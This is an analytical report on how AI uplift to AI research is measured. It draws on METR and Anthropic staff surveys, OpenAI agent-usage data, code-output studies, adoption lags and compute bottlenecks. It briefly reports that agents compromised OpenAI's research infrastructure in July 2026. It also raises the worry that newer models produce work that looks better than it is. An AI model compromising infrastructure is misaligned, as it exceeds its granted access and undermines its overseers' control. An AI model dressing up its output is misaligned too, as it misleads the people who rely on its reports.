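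Two models are also too few to test whether a benchmark ranks models correctly by uplift. A benchmark unrelated to research would put the more helpful of two models first half the time. With five models, it would get the whole order right by luck only 1 time in 120.

A relationship that holds for several old models may also fail for new ones. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the Remote Labor Index's human judges with an AI judge. It adjusted the AI judge until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human judges' 3.3%, but the AI judge then accepted far too much work from two newer models. A formula fitted to the uplift from past models could fail in the same way, particularly if newer models have learned to produce work that looks better than it is.

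## What researchers report about their own productivity

A company can ask its researchers how much AI helps them and get answers within days, even about a model that nobody outside the company has used. The answers can cover a whole job, including decisions about what to work on, which trials of single tasks leave out. But people may misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's 2025 trial showed.

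### METR's survey of technical workers

In a METR survey conducted from February to April 2026, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in value. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers.

For speed, respondents compared how long their tasks took with how long they would have taken without AI. METR also asked three questions about value. The first was how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many equally skilled copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third was what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI, so someone who would have needed two months should have answered one half.

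METR used the overlap between these questions to check whether respondents were consistent. The answers correlated only moderately, and the answers about months and fractions disagreed more than METR expected. METR found no clear difference between the number of copies and the number of months, though it had expected the number of copies to be higher because several people have to coordinate. Many respondents may have given roughly the same number for every question, based on a general impression of AI's benefit.

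METR also gave respondents points for suspicious answers, such as rating every activity identically or reporting that AI raised their speed but lowered the value of their work. It then removed the 10 respondents with the most points, out of 359. This screening filters out careless answers, but it can't detect a mistake that most people make consistently.

The sample may also favour AI enthusiasts, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and respondents who used AI more reported larger gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected for the overconfidence METR found in its trial, they may have overcorrected, or their work may be of a kind that AI helps less. METR weakly favours the first explanation, which would mean that the other groups' answers were too high.

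METR looked closely at the seven respondents who gave at least two answers of 10 or more to questions about value. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the quantity of work had grown more than its value.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That is consistent with a substantial productivity gain, but nobody had to pay, and METR used an AI model to estimate the salaries.

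### Why speed and value differ

People who get access to AI change which tasks they do. In May 2026, METR described how this produces three different measures of uplift.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, running experiments and writing analyses. Each experiment and each analysis takes 10 hours. AI then cuts an experiment to 2.5 hours but doesn't help with analyses. Suppose also that the value of a week's work is

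√(experiments × analyses).

Doubling both doubles the value, but if only experiments increase, each extra one adds less value than the last. With this formula, the researcher does best by spending half the week on each, before and after AI arrives.

| | Experiments | Analyses | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| With AI | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The old week's tasks would now take 25 hours instead of 40, so the uplift on old tasks is 40/25, or 1.6. The new week's tasks would have taken 100 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 100/40, or 2.5. The value of the work has doubled. When asked how much AI has sped up the work, this researcher could reasonably answer 1.6, 2 or 2.5, or even 4 if thinking only of experiments.

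The 1.6 figure understates the value because it leaves out the switch to more experiments, and the 2.5 figure overstates it because it counts each of the six extra experiments as worth 10 hours.

Economists have the same problem when they measure the cost of living. If chicken gets cheaper and beef doesn't, shoppers buy more chicken. An index based on last year's basket, called a Laspeyres index, misses what they gain by switching. An index based on this year's basket, called a Paasche index, exaggerates the gain, because they wouldn't have bought so much chicken at last year's price. In the uplift calculation, hours take the place of prices. Cunningham and Whitfill use a result by Konüs to show that the uplift in value lies between the two indexes, provided that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

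The gap between the measures depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. If every experiment needed its own analysis, the researcher would complete 3.2 of each, experiments would take up 20% of the week instead of half, and all three measures would be 1.6. Cunningham (2025) notes that data on how people divided their time before and after AI can be used to work out how substitutable the tasks are, and from that the overall gain. A survey that asks only for a speed-up doesn't collect these data.

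The ordering also depends on people knowing how much time AI saves on each task and choosing their tasks accordingly. If they wrongly believe AI makes a task faster, they may switch to that task and get less done. The uplift could then be lower on new tasks than on old ones.

METR was surprised that its survey didn't show a larger gap between speed and value. The two can differ widely when people use AI for low-value work. For example, if someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, their overall speed-up is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website is nearly worthless and AI helps with nothing else.

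METR (2026) estimated time savings from the coding-agent transcripts of seven of its technical staff. It warns that these estimates probably overstate the overall productivity gain from AI, because the transcripts contain only work that people chose to give an agent.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has asked its staff about productivity several times, but it has changed the question and the people who answer it:

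| Date and models | Question | Respondents | Reported productivity compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Claude in general | How Claude affects productivity | 132 engineers and researchers | About 1.5 times |
| Late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | Self-estimated uplift | Fewer than 20, described as power users | Median 2, mean over 3 |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Self-estimated uplift from the model | 16 staff | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
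| Spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | Uplift compared with no AI | About 130 technical staff | Geometric mean about 4 |
| November 2026, internal models | Not stated (informal reports) | Not stated | About 12 |

The 2025 questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, gave answer choices as ranges, such as getting 20–40% more done in the same time. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, staff also reported that 27% of their work with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Because of such tasks, a gain in speed is not the same as a gain in value.

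The next two figures come from system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about new models. wunan reported the result for Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, individual estimates ranged from 1.3 to 8 times. With only 16 respondents, one or two people could noticeably change the mean. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't add another model to the series because its extended staff survey was about Mythos Preview, as thezvi points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

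The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview got more attention than the earlier ones. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported a wide range of answers and wrote that the result matched its own experience. The figure is a geometric mean, which gives extremely high answers less weight than an ordinary average does, so a few enthusiasts probably didn't produce it by themselves. But the card didn't give the wording of the question or the number of respondents. METR describes the survey as a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack. Mentat describes a poll of 130 researchers, apparently the same one, with a median of about 4, and reports that Anthropic later said this median was probably inflated.

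*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the 4x figure means little without a definition. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is the uplift on new tasks. It could also mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as a workforce four times as large. In the most demanding sense, AI would help Anthropic as much as having staff who worked without it but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research estimated, with low confidence, that the speed-up in this last sense was about 1.55x, and guessed that well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than 4.

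The worked example can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 1.55 and 4, because its uplift on new tasks is only a quarter higher than its uplift in value. A gap that wide would require many low-value tasks with very large time savings, or considerable overestimation. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff tend to answer about their current tasks.

Cotra wrote that by November Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of around 12 from internal models, up from 4. Cotra said this fits the roughly tenfold uplift estimated from the company's recent progress. But that estimate is very uncertain, and nobody has published what the staff were asked or how many answered. The rise is therefore weak evidence about how much uplift grew over those months.

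Records of output are better evidence of a real change than self-reports. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Hiring more productive people can't explain that rise. The finding supports self-reports that productivity has increased, but not their estimates of how much, because more output needn't mean proportionally more value.

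### The survey in Anthropic's February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's automatic tests no longer showed that the model fell short, so it relied mainly on the 16-person survey of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

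METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) identifies the range of possible answers as the most serious problem with the survey's wording. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would have chosen the same answer, though a 45% chance would hardly be reassuring. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

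The framing may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff learned at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic asked only the five people who initially gave a more worrying answer to clarify what they meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that one of the five never answered the question directly, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

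METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that the model was automating research. It also objected that even a perfect answer to this question wouldn't have settled the matter, because AI could greatly speed up research without replacing any researcher.

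These flaws would make a model look less capable, whereas the usual problems with productivity surveys make it look more useful. Anthropic's staff may therefore not always be too optimistic in what they say about its models.

Anthropic asked 18 staff a similar question about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers but didn't hold one this time. The model could still make staff much more productive without being able to replace an entry-level hire.

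### How much to discount self-reports

METR's 2025 trial is the only study it knows of that has both surveyed people about a productivity effect and measured the same effect in an experiment. Developers in the trial believed they were working at about 1.25 times their normal speed, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated theirs by the same factor, a reported speed-up of 4 times would become 2.7 times, and one of 12 times would become 8 times.

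This correction is very rough. It comes from 16 developers using old tools on tasks they had chosen before knowing whether they could use AI, so it doesn't account for people switching to less valuable tasks. The error could shrink as people learn where AI fails, or grow as they hand over work they no longer watch closely. Even an error twice as large, a factor of 3, would leave a large gain if staff really report a factor of 12.

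Self-reports about a new model can also be misleading, because people may remember its most impressive results first. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff credited it with several major research contributions. The company investigated and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than staff had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Staff surveyed during those weeks could easily have reported their first impressions.

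The alternatives to surveys have become worse, however. METR expects trials to get more expensive as AI improves, because participants working without AI have to do more and more extra work. Outsiders can't run trials with a model that a company keeps to itself. Staff who use such a model every day may be the only people who can judge its effect on a whole research job, so a carefully worded survey of them is worth having even if the speed-up it estimates is uncertain by a factor of two.

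Researchers disagree about whom to survey. METR recommends managers and people who study productivity, who may judge gains more objectively than the people doing the work. Redwood Research would prefer employees who have thought carefully about the different meanings of uplift, even though they wouldn't be a representative sample. Either group would probably give better answers about value than a quick poll of everyone. METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly, so that changes in the sample aren't mistaken for changes in AI.

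### Reported uplift and benchmark scores

Reported uplift has risen along with benchmark scores, but not in step with them. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes results for three models on the same tests. In one test the model speeds up code that trains a language model, and in another it speeds up a kernel:

| Model | Training code | Kernel | Uplift reported by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
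| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 times as fast | 252 times as fast | Median 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 times as fast | 190 times as fast | Median 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times as fast | 399 times as fast | Geometric mean about 4 |

Mythos Preview has both the highest reported uplift and the highest scores. But between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the training score doubled while the median uplift stayed at 2. The kernel score fell, although Opus 4.6 reached 427 with experimental agent software, which is higher than Mythos Preview's score. The comparison covers only three models, with different groups of respondents and different kinds of average, so a formula that predicts uplift from either score would be close to guesswork.

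In METR's survey, which used consistent wording for both dates, the median respondent put the gain in value at a factor of 1.3 for March 2025, in retrospect, and 2 for March 2026. Over roughly the same period, the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's best public models rose about twelvefold, from about an hour to about 12 hours, while the reported factor rose by about half. If the reported factor grew at the same rate for another year, it would reach 3.1 in March 2027, but the median respondent forecast only 2.5.

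Respondents recalled the 1.3 figure from memory, and it refers to the same months in which METR's trial measured a slowdown. They are different people doing different work from the trial's participants, so AI may have helped them at the time. But if they too overestimated AI's benefit a year ago and have since become more realistic, the true gain grew faster than they report.

Even a close correlation over many models wouldn't show that higher scores cause higher uplift. During the same year, people gained experience with agents, companies improved the software around the models, and staff moved to work that suits AI. Respondents also usually know which model is newest and how well it scored, which could raise their estimates even if the model helped them no more than the last one. A company could check for this by giving staff two models without telling them which is which, then asking how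 much each helped.

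## Adoption, spending and the cost of changing how researchers work

Evaluators can score a new model within days of its release, but researchers gain nothing from it until they connect it to the laboratory's systems, learn what it does well and make time to review its work. Some of these obstacles only delay the gain, while others reduce it for as long as they last. A forecaster who mistakes a lasting obstacle for a delay will overestimate the eventual speed-up.

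### Obstacles between a capability and its use

On RE-Bench, an agent starts with a working computer and the files it needs. In a laboratory, it may lack permission to read a dataset or start a job on the cluster, or have no way to operate an internal tool. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's staff with outside organisations that can use the same agent, Codex. In June 2026, Codex generated 99.8% of the output tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's staff got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63.3% at the outside organisations. Johnston and colleagues argue that capability alone can't explain such differences, and point to access to files and systems, workers' skills and review processes. The two groups also do different work, which could account for part of the gap.

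Having to grant permissions and connect tools mostly delays the gain rather than reducing it, because later models can use the same connections. In the meantime, one missing connection can hold up a lot of work. If an agent could finish a five-step analysis but a person has to fetch the data for the third step, the analysis stops there until they do. Johnston and colleagues cite research by Demirer and colleagues in which productivity rose most where AI could carry out an unbroken chain of activities.

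Learning what to delegate also takes time, and researchers have to repeat some of that work for each new model. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours writing instructions and learning an agent's weaknesses, then saves five hours a week. The researcher recovers the time in six weeks. But if new models make half of that work obsolete every 13 weeks, the researcher spends 15 hours catching up each time, which reduces the lasting gain to just under four hours a week.

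Review capacity can permanently limit the gain from agents. Suppose engineers write 30 changes a day and their colleagues can review 40. If agents raise the number of changes to 90, only 40 a day get through, and the queue grows by 50 every day. The laboratory writes three times as many changes as before but merges only about 1.3 times as many. This won't improve with time unless the laboratory adds reviewers, speeds up checks or lets some changes skip human review.

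Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes before they can merge. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The tool is useful, but it would have missed most of these bugs, so people still need to review code.

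Security limits delay research at first and remain a burden afterwards. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reconfigured their work, though part of the fall came from a deliberate two-week pause. On 7 August, OpenAI began requiring researchers to run its GPT-6 Astra model in more secure environments.

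Over the next week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models in these workloads fell by a further 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. This implies that total use fell by only about 2%. Most processors stayed in use, but presumably on work that researchers had considered less valuable. Reconfiguring a project delays it once, while the extra approvals and monitoring take time for as long as the restrictions apply.

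The continuing cost of running agents also reduces the gain. According to The Rundown AI, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026 at the company's list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but processors running agents can't be used for experiments or customers at the same time. OpenAI sets no limit on its staff's AI use, so cost probably doesn't slow adoption there as it might in a university department.

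### OpenAI's usage record

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, median spending on them was over $600 a day, and the 90th percentile was over $7,000. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimated the recent growth rate from the same kind of spending data. The median's rise from $600 to $2,400 between August and October fits that estimate.

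Heavy users account for much of the total, so totals for the organisation are a poor measure of a typical researcher's usage. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day each, they alone add at least $700 to the daily average per researcher, which is more than the median researcher's whole usage in August.

OpenAI's best-known figure is that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, including the time of agents that other agents launch. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this amounts to 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, an elevenfold rise, and more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks that averaged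 at least four agents running at once.

An agent's running time doesn't measure how much work it does. A slow agent may take four hours to produce the same result that a fast one produces in one. An agent that monitors a training run overnight can log more hours than a workday, even if nothing goes wrong.

OpenAI also tracked the number of experiments per active experimenter. This number rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Codex use rose too, but OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly, and researchers would have run more experiments with the extra computing power even without Codex.

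In January, agents' output was mostly code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category of output had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. These categories describe what agents produce, so they are only indirect evidence of how researchers spend their own time.

More direct evidence comes from people who provide technical support. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with faulty experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. An agent that answers such a question can save time for both the researcher who asked and the colleague who would have answered.

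In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They attributed the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed to people, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, The Rundown AI reports. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that 60 people with the agents produce as much as 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. The implied gain is smaller if losing 40% of the team would reduce its output by less than 40%. Like other self-reported estimates, this one could be well off, but it is far below the elevenfold rise in running time.

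### Code at Anthropic and in the Codex repository

At Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level, though Anthropic believes this overstates the productivity gain. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

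Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share of code at 90% or more, because they include scripts and experimental code that never reach production. A share that high needn't mean a large gain in productivity. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code. Code volume has also surged outside the laboratories. GitHub received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, on course for roughly 14 times the 2025 total.

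Counting lines of code does not distinguish a renamed variable from a difficult repair. Epoch AI tried to correct for this by estimating how long each change to the public code of OpenAI's Codex would have taken by hand. It collected 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors.

For each pull request, Epoch AI gave three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) the title, description, commit messages, line counts and a sample of the changed code. Each model estimated how many hours one experienced engineer, already familiar with the project, would need to produce the same change without AI. Epoch AI divided the median estimate evenly among the days the contributor worked on the change, then added up each contributor's hours for each day. If someone did all the work on two changes in one day, and the estimates were 10 and 15 hours,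 that day counts as 25 hours of unassisted work.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

If the estimates are right, the last column is hard to explain without AI, because a person can't do more than 24 hours of work in a day. But on three out of four days in the latest quarter, the changes would have taken less than 12 hours by hand. The high figures for spring 2025 come from a small sample taken just after the project's launch, and the clear rise starts in early 2026.

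The estimates are uncertain. The three models almost always agreed on which changes were bigger, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates were consistently half the true time, 25% of days in the latest quarter would pass the 24-hour mark instead of 8%. When METR validated a similar method, the results were within a factor of two to three of human estimates, but METR used full transcripts of agents' work, which Epoch AI didn't have.

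Even with perfect estimates, the method would give only an upper bound on the time saved, because it counts work that nobody would have done by hand. In an extreme example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

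The Codex repository contains the software for a coding agent, not the experiments that go into a new model, so its contributors' gains are evidence about engineering at an AI company and may not apply to research.

### What activity counts add

Unlike benchmark scores, activity counts measure how much people use agents or how much they produce with them. These counts can rise even if the model hasn't improved, for example when a company buys more processors or lifts a spending limit. They can also rise without research speeding up, if the extra work has little value.

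Activity data help in interpreting a benchmark score. A model might score highly and still speed up research very little because nobody gives it harder work, as Hua suggested for the upgrades in the pull-request study. Low usage would therefore rule out a large speed-up from agents, whatever the benchmark scores. High usage shows that researchers find the agents worth using on their own problems, but it doesn't establish that the speed-up is large.

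The share of work that AI leads is more informative than a count of tokens or hours. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes it as one of three measures, along with how well people oversee agents and how companies allocate computing power. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the task from a broad prompt, with a person supervising.

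Anthropic's 26% figure for tasks led by Claude weights tasks by human working time. If that means the time they would take without AI, and if the tasks Claude led had needed no human time, staff would have finished everything 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The gain from these tasks is smaller because supervision takes time, though Claude's help with the other 74% could add to it. The 26% is also partly based on Claude's own ratings.

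Activity data are also available early. METR (2026) notes that a company can count agent hours every day, whereas faster progress in capabilities shows up only once a finished model has the new abilities. If a laboratory's models start improving faster, its earlier usage records can help explain why. Heavy use of agents in the preceding months would make AI a plausible cause, while flat usage would suggest another cause, such as more computing power. Individual success stories are less useful for this because, as METR points out, people are more likely to report successes than failures, and it is hard to compare AI's contribution with the human effort behind them.

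### How long adoption takes

Laboratory staff know the models well, can use them before the public does and, at OpenAI, face no usage limits, so laboratories might seem to avoid most of these delays. In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink argues that early access and large budgets for running models could give these companies a growing lead in research. On this view, laboratories put a model's capabilities to use so quickly that forecasters can ignore the delay.

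The dates of releases and changes in usage provide a rough test:

| Release | Later or earlier change in use | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code preview, February 2025 | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026 | 15 months |
| Codex, April 2025 | The average OpenAI engineer uses mostly Codex by December 2025 | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Days with 12 or more hours' worth of changes in the Codex repository rise from 7% to 18% in early 2026 | 1 to 4 months |
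| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | OpenAI researchers' spending climbs steeply from late July | 5 to 6 weeks before release |

The last row supports immediate adoption. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, discussed OpenAI's chart of researchers' spending. According to *Inside OpenAI*, a summary of that discussion, he guessed that the jump in late July came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. The model wasn't released publicly until September (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). If he is right, measuring the adoption lag from the public release would give a negative number. Outsiders can't measure the lag properly without knowing when staff got the model, and few companies publish that date.

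The first two rows are evidence against it. In August 2025, four months after OpenAI released the first version of Codex, roughly 40% of its employees used it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots*. But OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that Codex accounted for less than 10% of the average employee's tokens at that time. So even at the company that built Codex, many people who had tried it did most of their AI work with other tools.

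The engineers may have had good reason to wait. Early Codex ran only from a command line and used weaker models, and METR's trial in spring 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Willison describes November 2025 as the point when coding agents became noticeably more useful, and OpenAI's average engineer had switched by the following month. That was eight months after the first version of Codex, but perhaps only one month after the first version that was clearly worth switching to. OpenAI's legal, finance and recruiting departments switched later, around April 2026, but much faster than the engineers had.

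Switching tools is only the start of adoption. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median token use of OpenAI's researchers rose 56-fold, doubling about every five weeks, and their spending kept growing at a similar rate into the autumn. If researchers had adopted each model fully at once, their usage would have jumped when they got it and then levelled off. Months of steady growth suggest that they were still learning what to delegate. But new internal versions could have arrived often enough to produce the same pattern, since a series of small jumps would look like gradual learning in monthly figures.

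Laboratories probably start using a better model within weeks but take many months to reorganise their work around it. By then they usually have a newer one. If capability doubles every *T* months and working habits lag by *L* months, people work in ways that suit an agent with 2^(−*L*/*T*) times the current capability. Anthropic reports that time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, researchers with a four-month lag delegate as if the agent's time horizon were half its actual length, and those with an eight-month lag as if it were a quarter.

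A constant lag in adoption makes the speed-up at any given date smaller than current scores suggest, but doesn't slow its growth. The lag may be shrinking, since the OpenAI departments that switched later did so faster. If it is, usage will grow faster than the models improve for a while. Some of the growth in usage in 2026 may have come from people starting to use abilities that agents already had. Comparing that growth with the rise in benchmark scores over the same months would then overstate how much each extra point helps researchers.

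## Why faster researchers do not make a laboratory equally faster

A laboratory's experiments still have to run on the same processors, however quickly its staff adapt to agents. A researcher who now writes a training script in ten minutes instead of a day may still wait a week for the result. The labour speed-up should therefore be larger than the research speed-up, and a forecaster who starts from the labour speed-up has to estimate how much larger.

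### Work that AI doesn't speed up

Suppose testing an idea takes five days of planning, coding and analysis, then a five-day training run. If AI makes the staff's work ten times as fast, the test takes 5.5 days instead of ten, so it is only 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if AI made the staff's work instant, the training run would still take five days, and the test would be only twice as fast. Extending AI to more of the work therefore helps more than speeding up what it already does. Making the staff's half 20 times as fast instead of ten raises the overall speed-up from 1.8 to 1.9, while making 60% of the work ten times as fast raises it to 2.2. A benchmark result that shows agents doing a new part of the job may therefore matter more than a higher score on a familiar part.

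*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model of AI research in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, which could slow research even if AI could do every task.

A researcher can avoid some of the waiting by preparing the next experiment while the last one runs. But if everyone does this, the experiments compete for processors. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint on faster progress. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so a great deal of extra labour wouldn't bring an enormous speed-up.

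### Labour and experiment compute as two inputs

Economists use a production function to describe how two inputs combine. Let *L* be a laboratory's research labour and *K* its experiment compute, with both equal to 1 before AI helps. A Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights makes research effort √(*L* × *K*). Each 1% increase in labour then raises research effort by about half a percent, however much labour the laboratory already has. Ten times the labour with the same compute gives 3.2 times the research effort. Research effort has no ceiling in this function because enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute.

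The other common choice, a function with constant elasticity of substitution, lets the economist choose how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra labour becomes less and less useful unless compute grows too. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, research effort is

2 / (1/*L* + 1/*K*).

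Ten times the labour now gives only 1.8 times the effort, and no amount of labour can give more than 2 times. This matches the ten-day test because in both cases more labour shrinks only half of the total.

| Labour | Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 2 |

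A σ of 0.83 puts a firm limit on research speed, but the middle column shows that at ten times the labour, research speed is nearly the same as under Cobb–Douglas. Two people can therefore disagree about the limit and still agree about the next year or two.

Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, most likely lies between 0.83 and 1 for AI research. Studies of other industries mostly give lower values. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI research to about 6 times its present speed. Davidson finds any limit below 10 times implausible. The industrial studies typically compare workplaces where the ratio of labour to equipment differs by a factor of two, not a thousand, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. AI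 researchers can also replace a large experiment with a small one, an option that has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

The gain also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute has a weight of about two thirds, because that is roughly its share of research spending. In a Cobb–Douglas function, ten times the labour then gives only 2.2 times the research effort, compared with 3.5 times under Kwa's labour weight of 0.55. Spending is a good guide to the weights only if laboratories divide their money well between staff and processors, which a company short of good researchers may be unable to do.

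Running agents can also leave less compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share. If agents took a fifth of the compute that experiments had been using, ten times the labour would multiply effort by 2.8 instead of 3.2 under Cobb–Douglas, and by 1.5 instead of 1.8 with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5.

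### An attempt to measure substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that time. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying much more compute per researcher, while a company that needs both should change the ratio little. The estimate of σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute.

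Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations across the four companies. At that value, labour and compute would easily replace each other, and research could keep accelerating despite a shortage of processors.

They then tried a second version, which counts only the experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments need more compute as the models grow, so a laboratory can add processors every year and still be unable to run more of them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

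The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the data contain no variation in the model's central variable.

The assumed share may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%. A constant error wouldn't affect either estimate of σ, but a share that changed over time could bias both.

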